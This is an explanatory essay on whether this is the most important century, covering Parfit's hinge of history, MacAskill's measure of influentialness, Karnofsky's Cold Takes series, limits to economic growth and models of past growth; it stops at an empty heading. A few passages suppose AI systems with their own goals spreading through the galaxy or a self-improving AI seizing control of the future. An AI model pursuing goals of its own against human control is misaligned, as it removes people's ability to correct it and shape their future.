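# Is this the most important century? The case that the future will be radically unlike the present, and how to weigh it

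## What it means to call this the most important century

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. The phrase comes from Derek Parfit (1942–2017), an Oxford moral philosopher who made some version of the claim three times in about thirty years. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote "We live during the hinge of history", citing the speed of scientific change and the powers people would soon have over their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy.

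In a talk at the Oxford Union in June 2015 he went further, saying it now seemed fairly likely that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe. If so, he argued, only humans could give rise to a galaxy-wide civilization lasting billions of years, and this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe, because "we could blow it, we could end it".

Parfit never argued for any of this at length. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, reviewed these passages in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) and found that in print Parfit "simply asserts" the claim while discussing other topics. His one argument, made briefly in the talk, is that a single disaster, such as an asteroid impact, could kill everyone while we all live on one planet, so the danger should fall once people have settled other worlds. Others have since tried to supply the missing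 argument, most of them from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hinge of history* lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky among those who endorse the hypothesis outright.

### Three claims in one

People who call this the most important century are usually making three claims at once:

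- At some point the future will be radically unlike the present.
- The change will come this century.
- People alive now can steer it more than people who live later can.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Someone could accept radical change but not the date. Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes this position in *The Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes, although he doesn't hold it. He imagines a "conservative" reader who agrees that humanity will eventually settle the galaxy but expects it to take 500 years, which is longer than the time since Newton, or perhaps 100,000 years, if today's civilizations crumble and others rise and fall after them. The gap between that reader's forecast and Karnofsky's matters a great deal to someone choosing a career this year, even though, as he notes, it is less than a pixel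 wide on a chart of the galaxy's history.

Even if the change comes this century and is as large as the industrial revolution, people may not be able to do much about where it leads. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel asked his audience to picture an Englishman in 1780 who wants the industrial revolution to go well, in a way that would have a lasting and foreseeable effect on today's world. It's hard to say what he should have done, and the same goes for people who worked early on the wheel, steel or electricity. Garfinkel says the Englishman lacks leverage. To have it, he would need something that could go more than one way, that would stay on its course once set, and whose good and bad directions he could tell apart in advance.

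The three claims don't strictly build on one another, because a person could also believe in leverage without believing in the date. If a war in the 2030s would kill everyone, the people who prevent it have enormous influence over the far future, even if technology doesn't change radically until 2600. Parfit was similarly loose about dates. He spoke of "the next few centuries", and most of what he wanted to say didn't depend on which of them mattered most.

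### Influentialness

MacAskill proposed a measure for comparing the leverage of different centuries. He defined the *influentialness* of a time as the expected good that one unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time rather than investing it. The expected good is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

In one of MacAskill's examples, the best thing you can do with some money today is worth 1 unit of good. If you passed the money on, a person in the future would have a 50% chance of an option worth 2 units and a 50% chance of one worth only 0.5. The expected value of passing it on is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so passing it on is better. If the chance of the better option were only 10%, the expected value would be 0.65, and spending the money yourself would be better. MacAskill grants that treating future people as machines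 for turning resources into good outcomes is somewhat cold-hearted, but he needs to make this comparison.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in judging what to do. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, use a similar rough definition, on which positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time. The stronger version, as MacAskill formulated it in *'Longtermism'* (2019), replaces "a" with "the". A longtermist with money to give has an obvious reason to wait. Invested at a real return of 5% a year, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and if civilization may last for billions of years, a delay of two centuries matters very little. Spending now makes sense only if the present offers better opportunities than waiting does, so MacAskill asks whether this time is the *most* influential,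 not just a very influential one.

The definition has some surprising consequences. Because it measures the good a person can do, not the good they actually do, it counts someone as highly influential if in 1910 they knew what Hitler would go on to do and could have talked him out of politics, but chose not to. It does not count a hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape humanity's entire future but no way of knowing it. MacAskill says that such a person lived at an unusually *pivotal* time but not an influential one, because he could not have turned resources into expected good. Garfinkel's Englishman may be in much the same position. People today could also lack influence, either because no great opportunities exist or because nobody understands the existing ones well enough to use them.

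This thesis is narrower and bolder than Parfit's. MacAskill tests whether people alive today, rather than people some time in the next few centuries, are among the very most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), a reply to MacAskill's chapter, Andreas Mogensen objects that the second half of this formulation departs from Parfit's idea. If an astronomical number of people will live, humanity does not go extinct soon, so anyone who *knew* the hypothesis to be true would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction. For Parfit, the hinge is exactly the time when survival is in doubt. Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which seems right as a reading of Parfit. MacAskill says he isn't trying to interpret Parfit, and he thinks Parfit would have accepted only a weaker claim,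 that people alive now will rank among the most influential ever provided humanity gets through the coming few centuries.

### Karnofsky's two meanings

Karnofsky came to the question from forecasts about technology, and his version depends on two terms. *Transformative AI*, which he defined in a 2016 post, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out that this definition is based on AI's effects on the world, while terms like "artificial general intelligence" refer to what a system can do. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky uses PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, to mean any system, or collection of systems, that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He chose the term partly to avoid arguments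 about general intelligence. A set of narrower systems that separately write papers, design experiments and check each other's work would qualify.

In a supplementary post, Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, he separates two senses of the phrase.

In the first sense, this is the most important century for humans as they are now. Civilization could end this century, or change so much that humans of the present kind vanish or become a very small part of the population. This could happen through digital people, which are hypothetical computer simulations of people that think and act as people do and can be copied and sped up. It could also happen through AI systems that spread across the galaxy in pursuit of their own objectives. Either way, this century would be the best chance humans will ever have to influence what comes after them. Karnofsky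 gives at least a 50% chance that the century is the most important in this sense, if something like PASTA arrives before it ends.

The other sense covers all intelligent life in the galaxy. In this scenario, whatever takes over from humans builds very stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years and whose values no longer change. If enough about these civilizations is fixed this century, no later century anywhere in the galaxy could matter as much. He puts the chance of this at 25% or more, again assuming something like PASTA arrives, and warns that both figures are rough.

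These estimates are conditional on PASTA being developed this century. Elsewhere in the series, Karnofsky gives about a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100. If we treat that as the same event as PASTA, multiplying the probabilities gives lower bounds of roughly one in three for the first sense and one in six for the second. Those are still startlingly high, but they fall well short of confidence that the century is special.

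The first sense is also more modest than it may seem. Karnofsky says that the most important century for chimpanzees may have been one in which humans began to emerge. Similarly, the first bacteria could be said to have lived in the most important five-billion-year period, and a digital person in 2080 might claim to live in the most important decade. All of these claims could be true. So this century could be the most important for humans of the present kind even if MacAskill's hypothesis is false because the digital people of 2080 have still more influence. Karnofsky chose the phrase mainly as a wake-up call, and he writes that he would think the series importantly right even if the superlative turned out to be wrong. MacAskill's choice between spending and waiting, however, depends mostly on whether the superlative is right.

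His measure and Karnofsky's share one assumption, that influence requires foresight. Karnofsky responds to the complaint that earlier centuries have also shaped the future by arguing that their effects were chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions taken close to the transition.

### Two views of why now

Two different pictures of what is at stake lie behind the claim. The older is the *time of perils*, a limited period of unusually high extinction risk, after which the risk falls and stays low. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) imagined many planets on which a species discovers science, gains the power to destroy itself, and then either learns restraint or dies. Toby Ord gives the fullest version in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that over the next few centuries it will either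 protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future. He frames this in terms of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity's future could have been worth, for example through a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he dates the start of the period to the first atomic explosion in 1945. One of his cases is from 27 October 1962, when the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba, under attack from American depth charges, ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. The political officer consented, but the commander of the flotilla, who happened to be on that submarine rather than one of the other three, refused. MacAskill points out that high risk on its own does not make a time special. If later centuries will be more dangerous still, they may matter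 more; if the danger never falls, there is little future left to protect; and if nobody can reduce it, the question has no practical importance.

The other picture is *value lock-in*, a state in which the values or institutions of one time control the future indefinitely. MacAskill associates it above all with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In their scenario, someone builds an AI that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself further, and within perhaps days or weeks it is more capable than all of humanity together. It can then use the resources of the accessible universe for any purpose. If its makers gave it human values, those values determine the future, and if they failed, its own goals do. This would be decisive even if nobody died, and the outcome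 could be very good. The scenario also places nearly everything of importance within a few decades, which is why MacAskill is suspicious of it. Karnofsky's second meaning is related to this view, and his introduction to *The Most Important Century* (Karnofsky, 2021) credits Bostrom and Yudkowsky as a general influence.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Physical limits on growth help us judge whether the future will ever be radically unlike the present. They can show that the present pace of growth has to end, but not when. The long record of past economic growth and economists' models of a growth explosion also help us judge whether radical change will come, and how suddenly it could. The most direct evidence for the claim that it will come this century is measurements of what AI systems can do and forecasts based on those measurements.

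Evidence about leverage is harder to get. We can use prior probabilities to estimate how surprised we should be, before looking at specific evidence, to find ourselves among the most influential people ever. We can also compare eras to see whether the ability to do good has risen or fallen over time, and use arguments about permanence to judge whether anything decided now would last.

MacAskill's change of mind illustrates why it helps to keep these separate. In his 2020 chapter he judged the hinge of history hypothesis quite unlikely. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He cited rapid growth in computing power, better algorithms, and AI systems' strong results on tests of machine-learning research. He had also come to trust detailed reasoning about how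 things work more than the general argument that any given time is unlikely to be special. Nearly all of this is evidence about timing, so it makes a transformation this century more likely but barely changes the case of the Englishman of 1780.

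## Whether present growth can last, and what could follow it

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, and most people plan as if that will continue. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calls this outlook "Business As Usual". He uses simple arithmetic to argue that the growth we think of as normal is a brief episode, and that something very different has to follow it.

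### Counting atoms

Karnofsky assumes that world output grows 2% a year after inflation. It has recently grown faster, but partly because poorer countries are catching up, so he uses a rate closer to that of the richest economies. At 2%, the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have doubled about 234 times and be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as today's (1.02⁸²⁰⁰).

He then compares this with the number of atoms in the galaxy. Dividing a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, gives about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Even travelling at the speed of light, we couldn't reach most of them in 8,200 years. So if growth continued at 2% for that long, each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

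MacAskill makes a version of the same calculation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of it, 2% growth would make the world 10⁸⁶ times richer in 10,000 years. This figure is larger than Karnofsky's only because it covers a longer period at the same growth rate. The extra 1,800 years multiply the economy by another 3 × 10¹⁵.

The argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who claimed in *Limits to growth* (2009), on his blog Overcoming Bias, that current growth rates are physically impossible to sustain for ten thousand years. In the passage that Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes, he assumes the world economy doubles every 15 years, or grows about 4.7% a year, and calculates that it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ over that period. Divided among 10⁷⁰ atoms, that is 10¹³⁰ of today's economies per atom.

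Similar calculations for energy and computing give much earlier limits. The physicist Tom Murphy considered energy use growing at 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. At that rate, people would need the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and the output of all the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars 1,100 years later. Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth* cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that if computing power kept doubling every two years, it would reach its theoretical limit within 250 years. But an economy can grow without using more energy, for example by writing better software, so these limits don't determine how long growth in economic value can last.

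### Does value need matter?

The economist Bryan Caplan raised this objection on Econlib (2009). "Economics is about value, not matter," he wrote. If people come to accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, he saw no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't continue forever inside simulations. In the EA Forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*, a reader pointed out that Jeff Bezos has 78 organs and $200 billion, or about $3 billion per organ, and that this ratio is no guide to how rich he could become. Output per atom might be an equally poor guide to how far the economy could grow. Karnofsky conceded in the same thread that the atom comparison is more an aid to intuition than an airtight argument.

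Karnofsky replies at greater length in a follow-up post, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, where he grants that a small amount of matter could in principle hold an enormous amount of value. Suppose someone discovers an experience that the market values at $10⁸⁵, which is 10⁷¹ times what the world now produces in a year. If one person had it, the economy would be that large while using only the 10²⁸ or so atoms in a human body. But someone who valued the experience that much and didn't mind risk would happily accept a gamble that gave them a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of winning it and killed them at once if they lost. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took this gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that every one of them died.

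Karnofsky also tries a more generous assumption, that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. A perfect year would be one made up entirely of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would take about 9,000 years to reach the value of a perfect year for as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy. (Karnofsky says 9,150, partly because he puts ten times too many seconds in a year.) If growth continued for another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better than perfect.

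All of this is possible, and Karnofsky doesn't claim otherwise. He argues that anyone able to produce that much value would have to understand what makes experiences valuable and how to arrange matter to get the most of it. People with that understanding would probably approach the limits quickly, rather than growing towards them at 2% a year for thousands of years. This is the best part of his reply, because it doesn't depend on the number of atoms.

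Whether growth can last depends on what "growth" means. Karnofsky assumes that 2% growth gives people 2% more of whatever is valuable about today's output, and sets aside the problem that official statistics don't measure this. One reader noted that if machines could make almost any good for almost nothing, measured output might fall while everyone became better off. Another suggested that very rich people with nothing left to buy might pay huge sums for trivial services, and measured output would then rise sharply without life getting much better.

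### A ceiling set by physics

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, try to strengthen the argument. They look 100,000 years ahead, when 2% annual growth would have multiplied the economy by 10⁸⁶⁰, and ask what the whole galaxy could yield. If people turned all of it into plutonium, valued at the 2007 price, the average annual return on everything humanity could invest today would be 0.075%. If they turned it into human beings instead, with no allowance for air or food, there would be 4 × 10⁴⁰ people. The return would then be 0.08% if each person produced $1 million a year, 0.1% if each produced as much as the whole world does now, and still only 0.3% if each produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year.

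Settlers can't travel faster than light, so the volume of space they can reach grows at most with the cube of time. In ten times as long, they can reach up to a thousand times as much space. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any such increase, however slow the growth and however much value each cubic metre holds. So if there is any limit to the value that a given amount of matter can hold, exponential growth has to end.

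Sandberg and Manheim argue that there is such a ceiling, because a finite region can only be in finitely many states and a person choosing among them can only rank finitely many options. They apply this even to someone who thinks one good is infinitely better than another. Suppose one A is better than any number of Bs, one B is better than any number of Cs, and the universe has room for at most M of each. Let a C be worth 1, a B worth M + 1 and an A worth (M + 1)². Then a single B outweighs all the Cs that could exist, and a single A outweighs all the Bs and Cs together, without any infinite values. (The paper's own formula makes an A worth M² + 1, which is slightly too little, but the method works.)

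A finite limit can still be extremely high. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the galaxy could store at most about 10¹³⁴ bits of information. The largest number that could be stored in that many bits would have about 3 × 10¹³³ digits, while 10⁸⁶⁰ has only 861. If value could be as large as that number, 2% growth could continue for more than 10¹³⁵ years. They reply that no sensible idea of value consists only of storing huge numbers, which seems right but is a judgement about value rather than a result in physics.

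If value instead rises in proportion to the number of bits, the limit is close again. Readers of Karnofsky's post calculated that the galaxy can hold about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits, using the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. Even if today's entire economy counts as a single bit, 2% annual growth would reach that number in about 12,400 years. A reader in the *This Can't Go On* thread quotes a 2009 comment by Toby Ord, who wrote that even if a bound exists, we may not know what it is or how fast it rises with volume.

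The atom count doesn't prove that 2% growth must end within 8,200 years, because growth could last longer if a little matter can hold vastly more value than anyone now imagines, or if physicists are badly wrong about what is possible. But either of those would also make the future radically unlike the present. The argument makes it hard to believe in the future most people assume, in which life goes on much as it does now and people get a few percent richer each year for thousands of years.

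### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Karnofsky sees three main possibilities once we stop assuming steady growth.

In *stagnation*, growth slows until it more or less stops, and people argue over how to divide what they have. This could happen long before anyone reaches a cosmic limit, because new ideas could become too hard to find. Of the three scenarios, stagnation is the closest to what economists predict. Vinding notes in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that their long-range projections generally show growth rates continuing to decline.

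In an *explosion*, growth speeds up until it approaches the limits. Karnofsky finds this more likely than a gradual slowdown because growth has accelerated over the long run, and David Roodman's extrapolation of that history reaches infinity this century. An explosion would have to be short. An economy that doubled every year would be 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ times its present size after 250 years, and one that doubled every month would grow by a factor larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy within 20 years. Growth would then have to slow or stop, so even an explosion would probably end in a kind of stagnation, though with a far larger economy.

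In a *collapse*, a global catastrophe sets civilization back so far that it never again grows as fast as it does today. Human extinction is the extreme case. Karnofsky, following Ord, thinks that asteroids and other natural disasters are unlikely to cause such a catastrophe, and that nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced AI are more serious dangers, though the risks are very hard to estimate.

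The forecast excludes thousands of years of steady growth, so one reader was a little unfair to call it uninformative for allowing the economy to get much bigger, get much smaller, stay the same or do something else. But it gives no probabilities for these alternatives, and they call for very different preparations.

Karnofsky also argues that if growth at today's pace can last at most another 82 centuries, this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. That conclusion depends on the disputed limit of 8,200 years, and it doesn't establish whether fast growth gives people more influence over the future.

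### Are all possible views wild?

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky argues there's a good chance that people or their successors will develop the means to settle the galaxy soon after a burst of progress this century. He admits that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur, and that this suspicion kept him sceptical for years, but he replies that the alternatives are strange too.

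A conservative reader might expect settling the galaxy to take 100,000 years, which is less than a thousandth of one percent of the universe's age of about 13.8 billion years. Even on this view, we live just before the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to widely populated, and we are among the first of an enormous number of people.

The sceptic thinks settlement of the galaxy will never happen, and could be right for many reasons. Settlements around other stars may be impossible to build or maintain. People may not want to build them, or may stop one another from trying. Humanity may destroy itself first, although if it did so by building AI with aims of its own, the AI might settle the galaxy instead. Aliens may get there before us, or may already be here and hiding. Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%. But he calls it wild to be *nearly certain* that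 one of them is true, because that requires great confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over a very long time.

This is a reasonable argument against dismissing the idea, but it doesn't quite justify his title. Someone who gives settlement a 20% chance isn't claiming to know anything extraordinary. And if the sceptic is right, our era is not the start of a galactic civilization, however unusual its growth rate.

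The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens among so many stars, also matters here. Karnofsky relies on a 2018 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Common Dreams (2021) summarises his use of it as suggesting that we may be the only intelligent beings in the galaxy and perhaps well beyond it. If the unlikely steps towards intelligent life were the origin of life or the evolution of brains, humans have already got past the hardest part. Karnofsky says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy would count heavily against his view, because whatever had kept those species from spreading would probably stop us as well. Rarity alone makes Earth an unusual place, but it makes this an unusual time only if settlement of the galaxy is still to come.

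### Digital people and the settlement of the galaxy

The civilization Karnofsky imagines may not consist mainly of biological humans. In another post in the series, *The Duplicator*, he asks what would happen if a machine could copy people. Raising and educating a researcher takes about two decades, but a copy could start work at once. Her discoveries would help pay for more copies, who would make more discoveries. Digital people would have the same effect, since copying them would only mean copying software. On fast enough computers, they might do as much in a year as humans do in hundreds or thousands of years.

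Digital people would also find it easier to live in space than biological humans would. Their settlements would need computers and a source of power, but no air, farms or gravity. Karnofsky imagines spacecraft that land on a planet or asteroid, mine it, and build robots, solar panels and computers there. Reaching the edge of the galaxy would take about 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast spacecraft today, though he thinks this is a large overestimate of the time needed. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that it would take at least about 60,000 years, traveling at nearly the speed of light.

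The distances and the speed limit are well established, but most of the rest is speculative. Nobody has made a working simulation of a human brain. Karnofsky thinks it would be strange if brains were so special that no computer could ever do what they do. This is a reason to think digital people are possible, but it doesn't show that anyone will create them soon or that they would be conscious. Settlement would need machines that survive extremely long journeys and then build an industry without help from Earth. Readers who cite Murphy's work doubt that this can be done, because space is so hostile and energy shortages on Earth may come first. Keeping a civilization going for billions of years afterwards is even more speculative. Karnofsky also doesn't assume that spreading through the galaxy would be good, especially if it prevented other life from ever emerging.

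### The missing date

Many people tell Karnofsky that this question can wait a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he gives the longtermist's answer that it's worth looking for ways to affect the lives of future people because there may be so many of them. He also imagines an observer who had watched the whole history of life, to whom a trend that started 200 years ago and might last a few thousand more would seem very brief.

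This is a useful reason to stop treating the present as normal, but it gives no reason to expect growth to end this century rather than in one of the next eighty. If all we knew was that steady growth must end within 82 centuries, and we had no reason to favour one century over another, the chance of it ending in any given century would be about 1.2%. Sandberg and Manheim say that the end of exponential growth would be a kind of hinge of history, but that it need not be near, and that a separate argument would have to show that choices made around that time couldn't be reversed later.

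The date when growth must end depends far more on the growth rate than on the size of the galaxy. The 234 doublings in Karnofsky's calculation take 8,200 years at 2% a year, but would take only 234 years if the economy doubled every year.

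## What the record of past economic growth shows

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. In the Middle Ages a doubling took centuries, and the earliest doublings probably took millennia. If growth has a lasting tendency to speed up, explosive growth this century would continue an old pattern. If the growth rate jumped once, during the industrial revolution, and then steadied, explosive growth would need some new cause. Economists have tried to determine which is true using estimates of population and output that go back ten thousand years or more.

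### Estimating output in 10,000 BCE

For most of history nobody recorded world output, so researchers multiply estimates of population and output per person. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people each producing $400 a year in 1990 prices, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. That puts annual world output at $1.6 billion. The same series reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019.

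The population figures come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Figures for dates after 200 BCE rely on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and earlier ones on archaeology and anthropology. Other published estimates rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because researchers copied and adjusted each other's numbers, as Roodman explains in his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The makers of one large database put the uncertainty at ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for the year 1 and ±25% for 1700.

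Figures for earlier periods are less reliable. One paper put the human population at half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman found that the paper's figures for inhabited area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. He wrote to the author, who readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

Income is even harder to estimate. Maddison has world estimates before 1500 only for the years 1 and 1000, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death. The economist Brad DeLong (1998) inferred early incomes from the speed of population growth. He estimated that income rose by about a fifth between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison later estimated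 that it fell a little.

These errors don't cast doubt on the overall rise. Output has grown about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE, and the increase would still be enormous if the estimate for 10,000 BCE were off by a factor of two. But the errors do affect estimates of how growth changed along the way, which is what people disagree about.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose an economy takes 100 years to double. If every later doubling also takes 100 years, growth is exponential, and after 1,000 years the economy is 1,024 times its original size. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (100 years, then 50, 25, 12.5 and so on), growth is hyperbolic, and the economy reaches 1,024 times its original size just before year 200. Because 100 + 50 + 25 + … adds up to 200, its size goes to infinity at year 200.

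One equation covers both cases:

growth rate = s × (size)ᴮ

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, growth is exponential, at a constant rate. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the example. With any B above zero, the economy reaches infinite size in a finite time. With B = 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the last, and the economy in the example would reach infinity after about 315 years.

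In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have chosen as a joke. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered an explanation for the curve by combining two older ideas. The first is that more people means more inventors. Any number of people can use an invention without using it up, so if each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people alive. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology lets the land feed more people, and population grows until income falls back to subsistence. Together they imply that the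 growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, so B is 1.

Kremer tested this on 37 periods from 1 million BC to 1990. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for every extra billion people alive. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods more weight. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got 1.03, close to the predicted 1.

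Random errors in the early figures don't explain this result, because they would weaken it. Underestimating the population in one year makes growth over the next period look too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. Kremer worried more that the people who compiled the data had a theory in mind. But McEvedy and Jones seem to have pictured population jumping after a major invention and then levelling off, which isn't Kremer's theory.

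His other test compares regions that were isolated from one another, so it doesn't need a long series. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been ahead when Europeans arrived. The Old World was the most advanced in 1500, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then Australia, and then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If size made no difference, the four regions still inhabited would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order.

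That is good evidence that population mattered before industry, but the sample is only four regions, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as size.

Kremer didn't predict that growth would explode. In the fuller version of his model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, and population growth slows and then declines. In his data, it had already fallen from 2.0% a year in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1980s.

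### A series of sudden changes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), Robin Hanson describes two million years of output as a few long periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last, rather than as a smooth acceleration. He fitted two versions of this model, one that adds up four separate modes and one with three modes that can blend into each other gradually.

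| Mode | Doubling time, four modes | Dominant from | Doubling time, three modes | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear name) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

On this view, a new mode begins as a small sector that grows quickly inside the old economy and eventually takes it over. Hanson's best candidate for the sector that started the industrial mode is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

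Both of Hanson's versions differ from the data by less than 2% on average. The best hyperbola differs by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. But each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola needs only three, so some of their closer fit comes from flexibility.

Hanson then estimates how fast the economy would grow in another mode. In the three-mode version, which he prefers, each new mode was between about 150 and 240 times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every one to two weeks. The four-mode version gives a doubling time between 18 days and four years. His forecasts changed as he worked on the idea. In a mailing-list message of June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. By December 2000 he was describing a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

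The timing of the next transition is even less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings as an earlier mode did, it ends in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 in the four-mode version, and in 1976 or 1996 in the three-mode version. Two or three past transitions can't support a forecast of the next one, and Hanson claims only that they "weakly" suggest it.

The three-mode version also predicts faster growth than has occurred since. At the crossover in 2020, the growth rate would be the average of the farming and industrial rates, about 5.5% a year. At that rate, the economy would double every 12 or 13 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

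### A curve that allows for chance

Roodman tested whether a model of past growth would still project infinite output once it allowed for chance. He adapted an equation from finance that economists use to describe prices that move partly at random. It has three parts: growth at a rate that rises with the size of the economy, a constant rate of decay, and random shocks that represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. He fitted it to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and estimated B, which measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. B would be 0 if growth were exponential.

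Roodman then ran 10,000 simulated histories from the same starting point. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so the curve summarizes those twelve thousand years well. When he started the simulations from 2019, the median one reached infinite output in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The estimated chance of never reaching it was 1 in 10⁶⁹, but that figure means very little because it holds only if the equation is right.

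The early data are poor, but this barely affects the projected date. Roodman got 2043 when he moved all the figures to the top of their error ranges and 2050 when he moved them to the bottom. When he added estimates going back to a million BCE, he got 2060 using yearly figures after 1950 and 2041 using one figure per decade.

Recent data matter much more. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median projected date for the explosion was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of ordinary growth moved it to 2047. The projected explosion was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019, and the date will keep receding if growth stays ordinary.

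The model also fails a test that Roodman ran. For each date, he fitted the equation only to earlier data and checked where actual output fell in the range of predictions. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across that range. Instead, output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and in the low percentiles at every date since 1990. Nineteenth-century growth was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

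Other series give very different results. For population alone, the median explosion date is 2175. The equation fits output per person so badly that the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE.

Roodman argues that the curve is worth taking seriously because standard economic models produce accelerating growth once technology depends on investment, as the other inputs do. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. Investment is then four times as large, which takes each input from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output thus grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that technology and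 population grow at fixed rates set outside the model.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He thinks a model that predicts it has left out something that will start to matter, such as the time people need to adopt inventions, or physical limits. In one simulation he added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output shot up, then crashed to nearly nothing when the resources ran out. He concludes that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could spike or plunge.

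### One break or a lasting tendency

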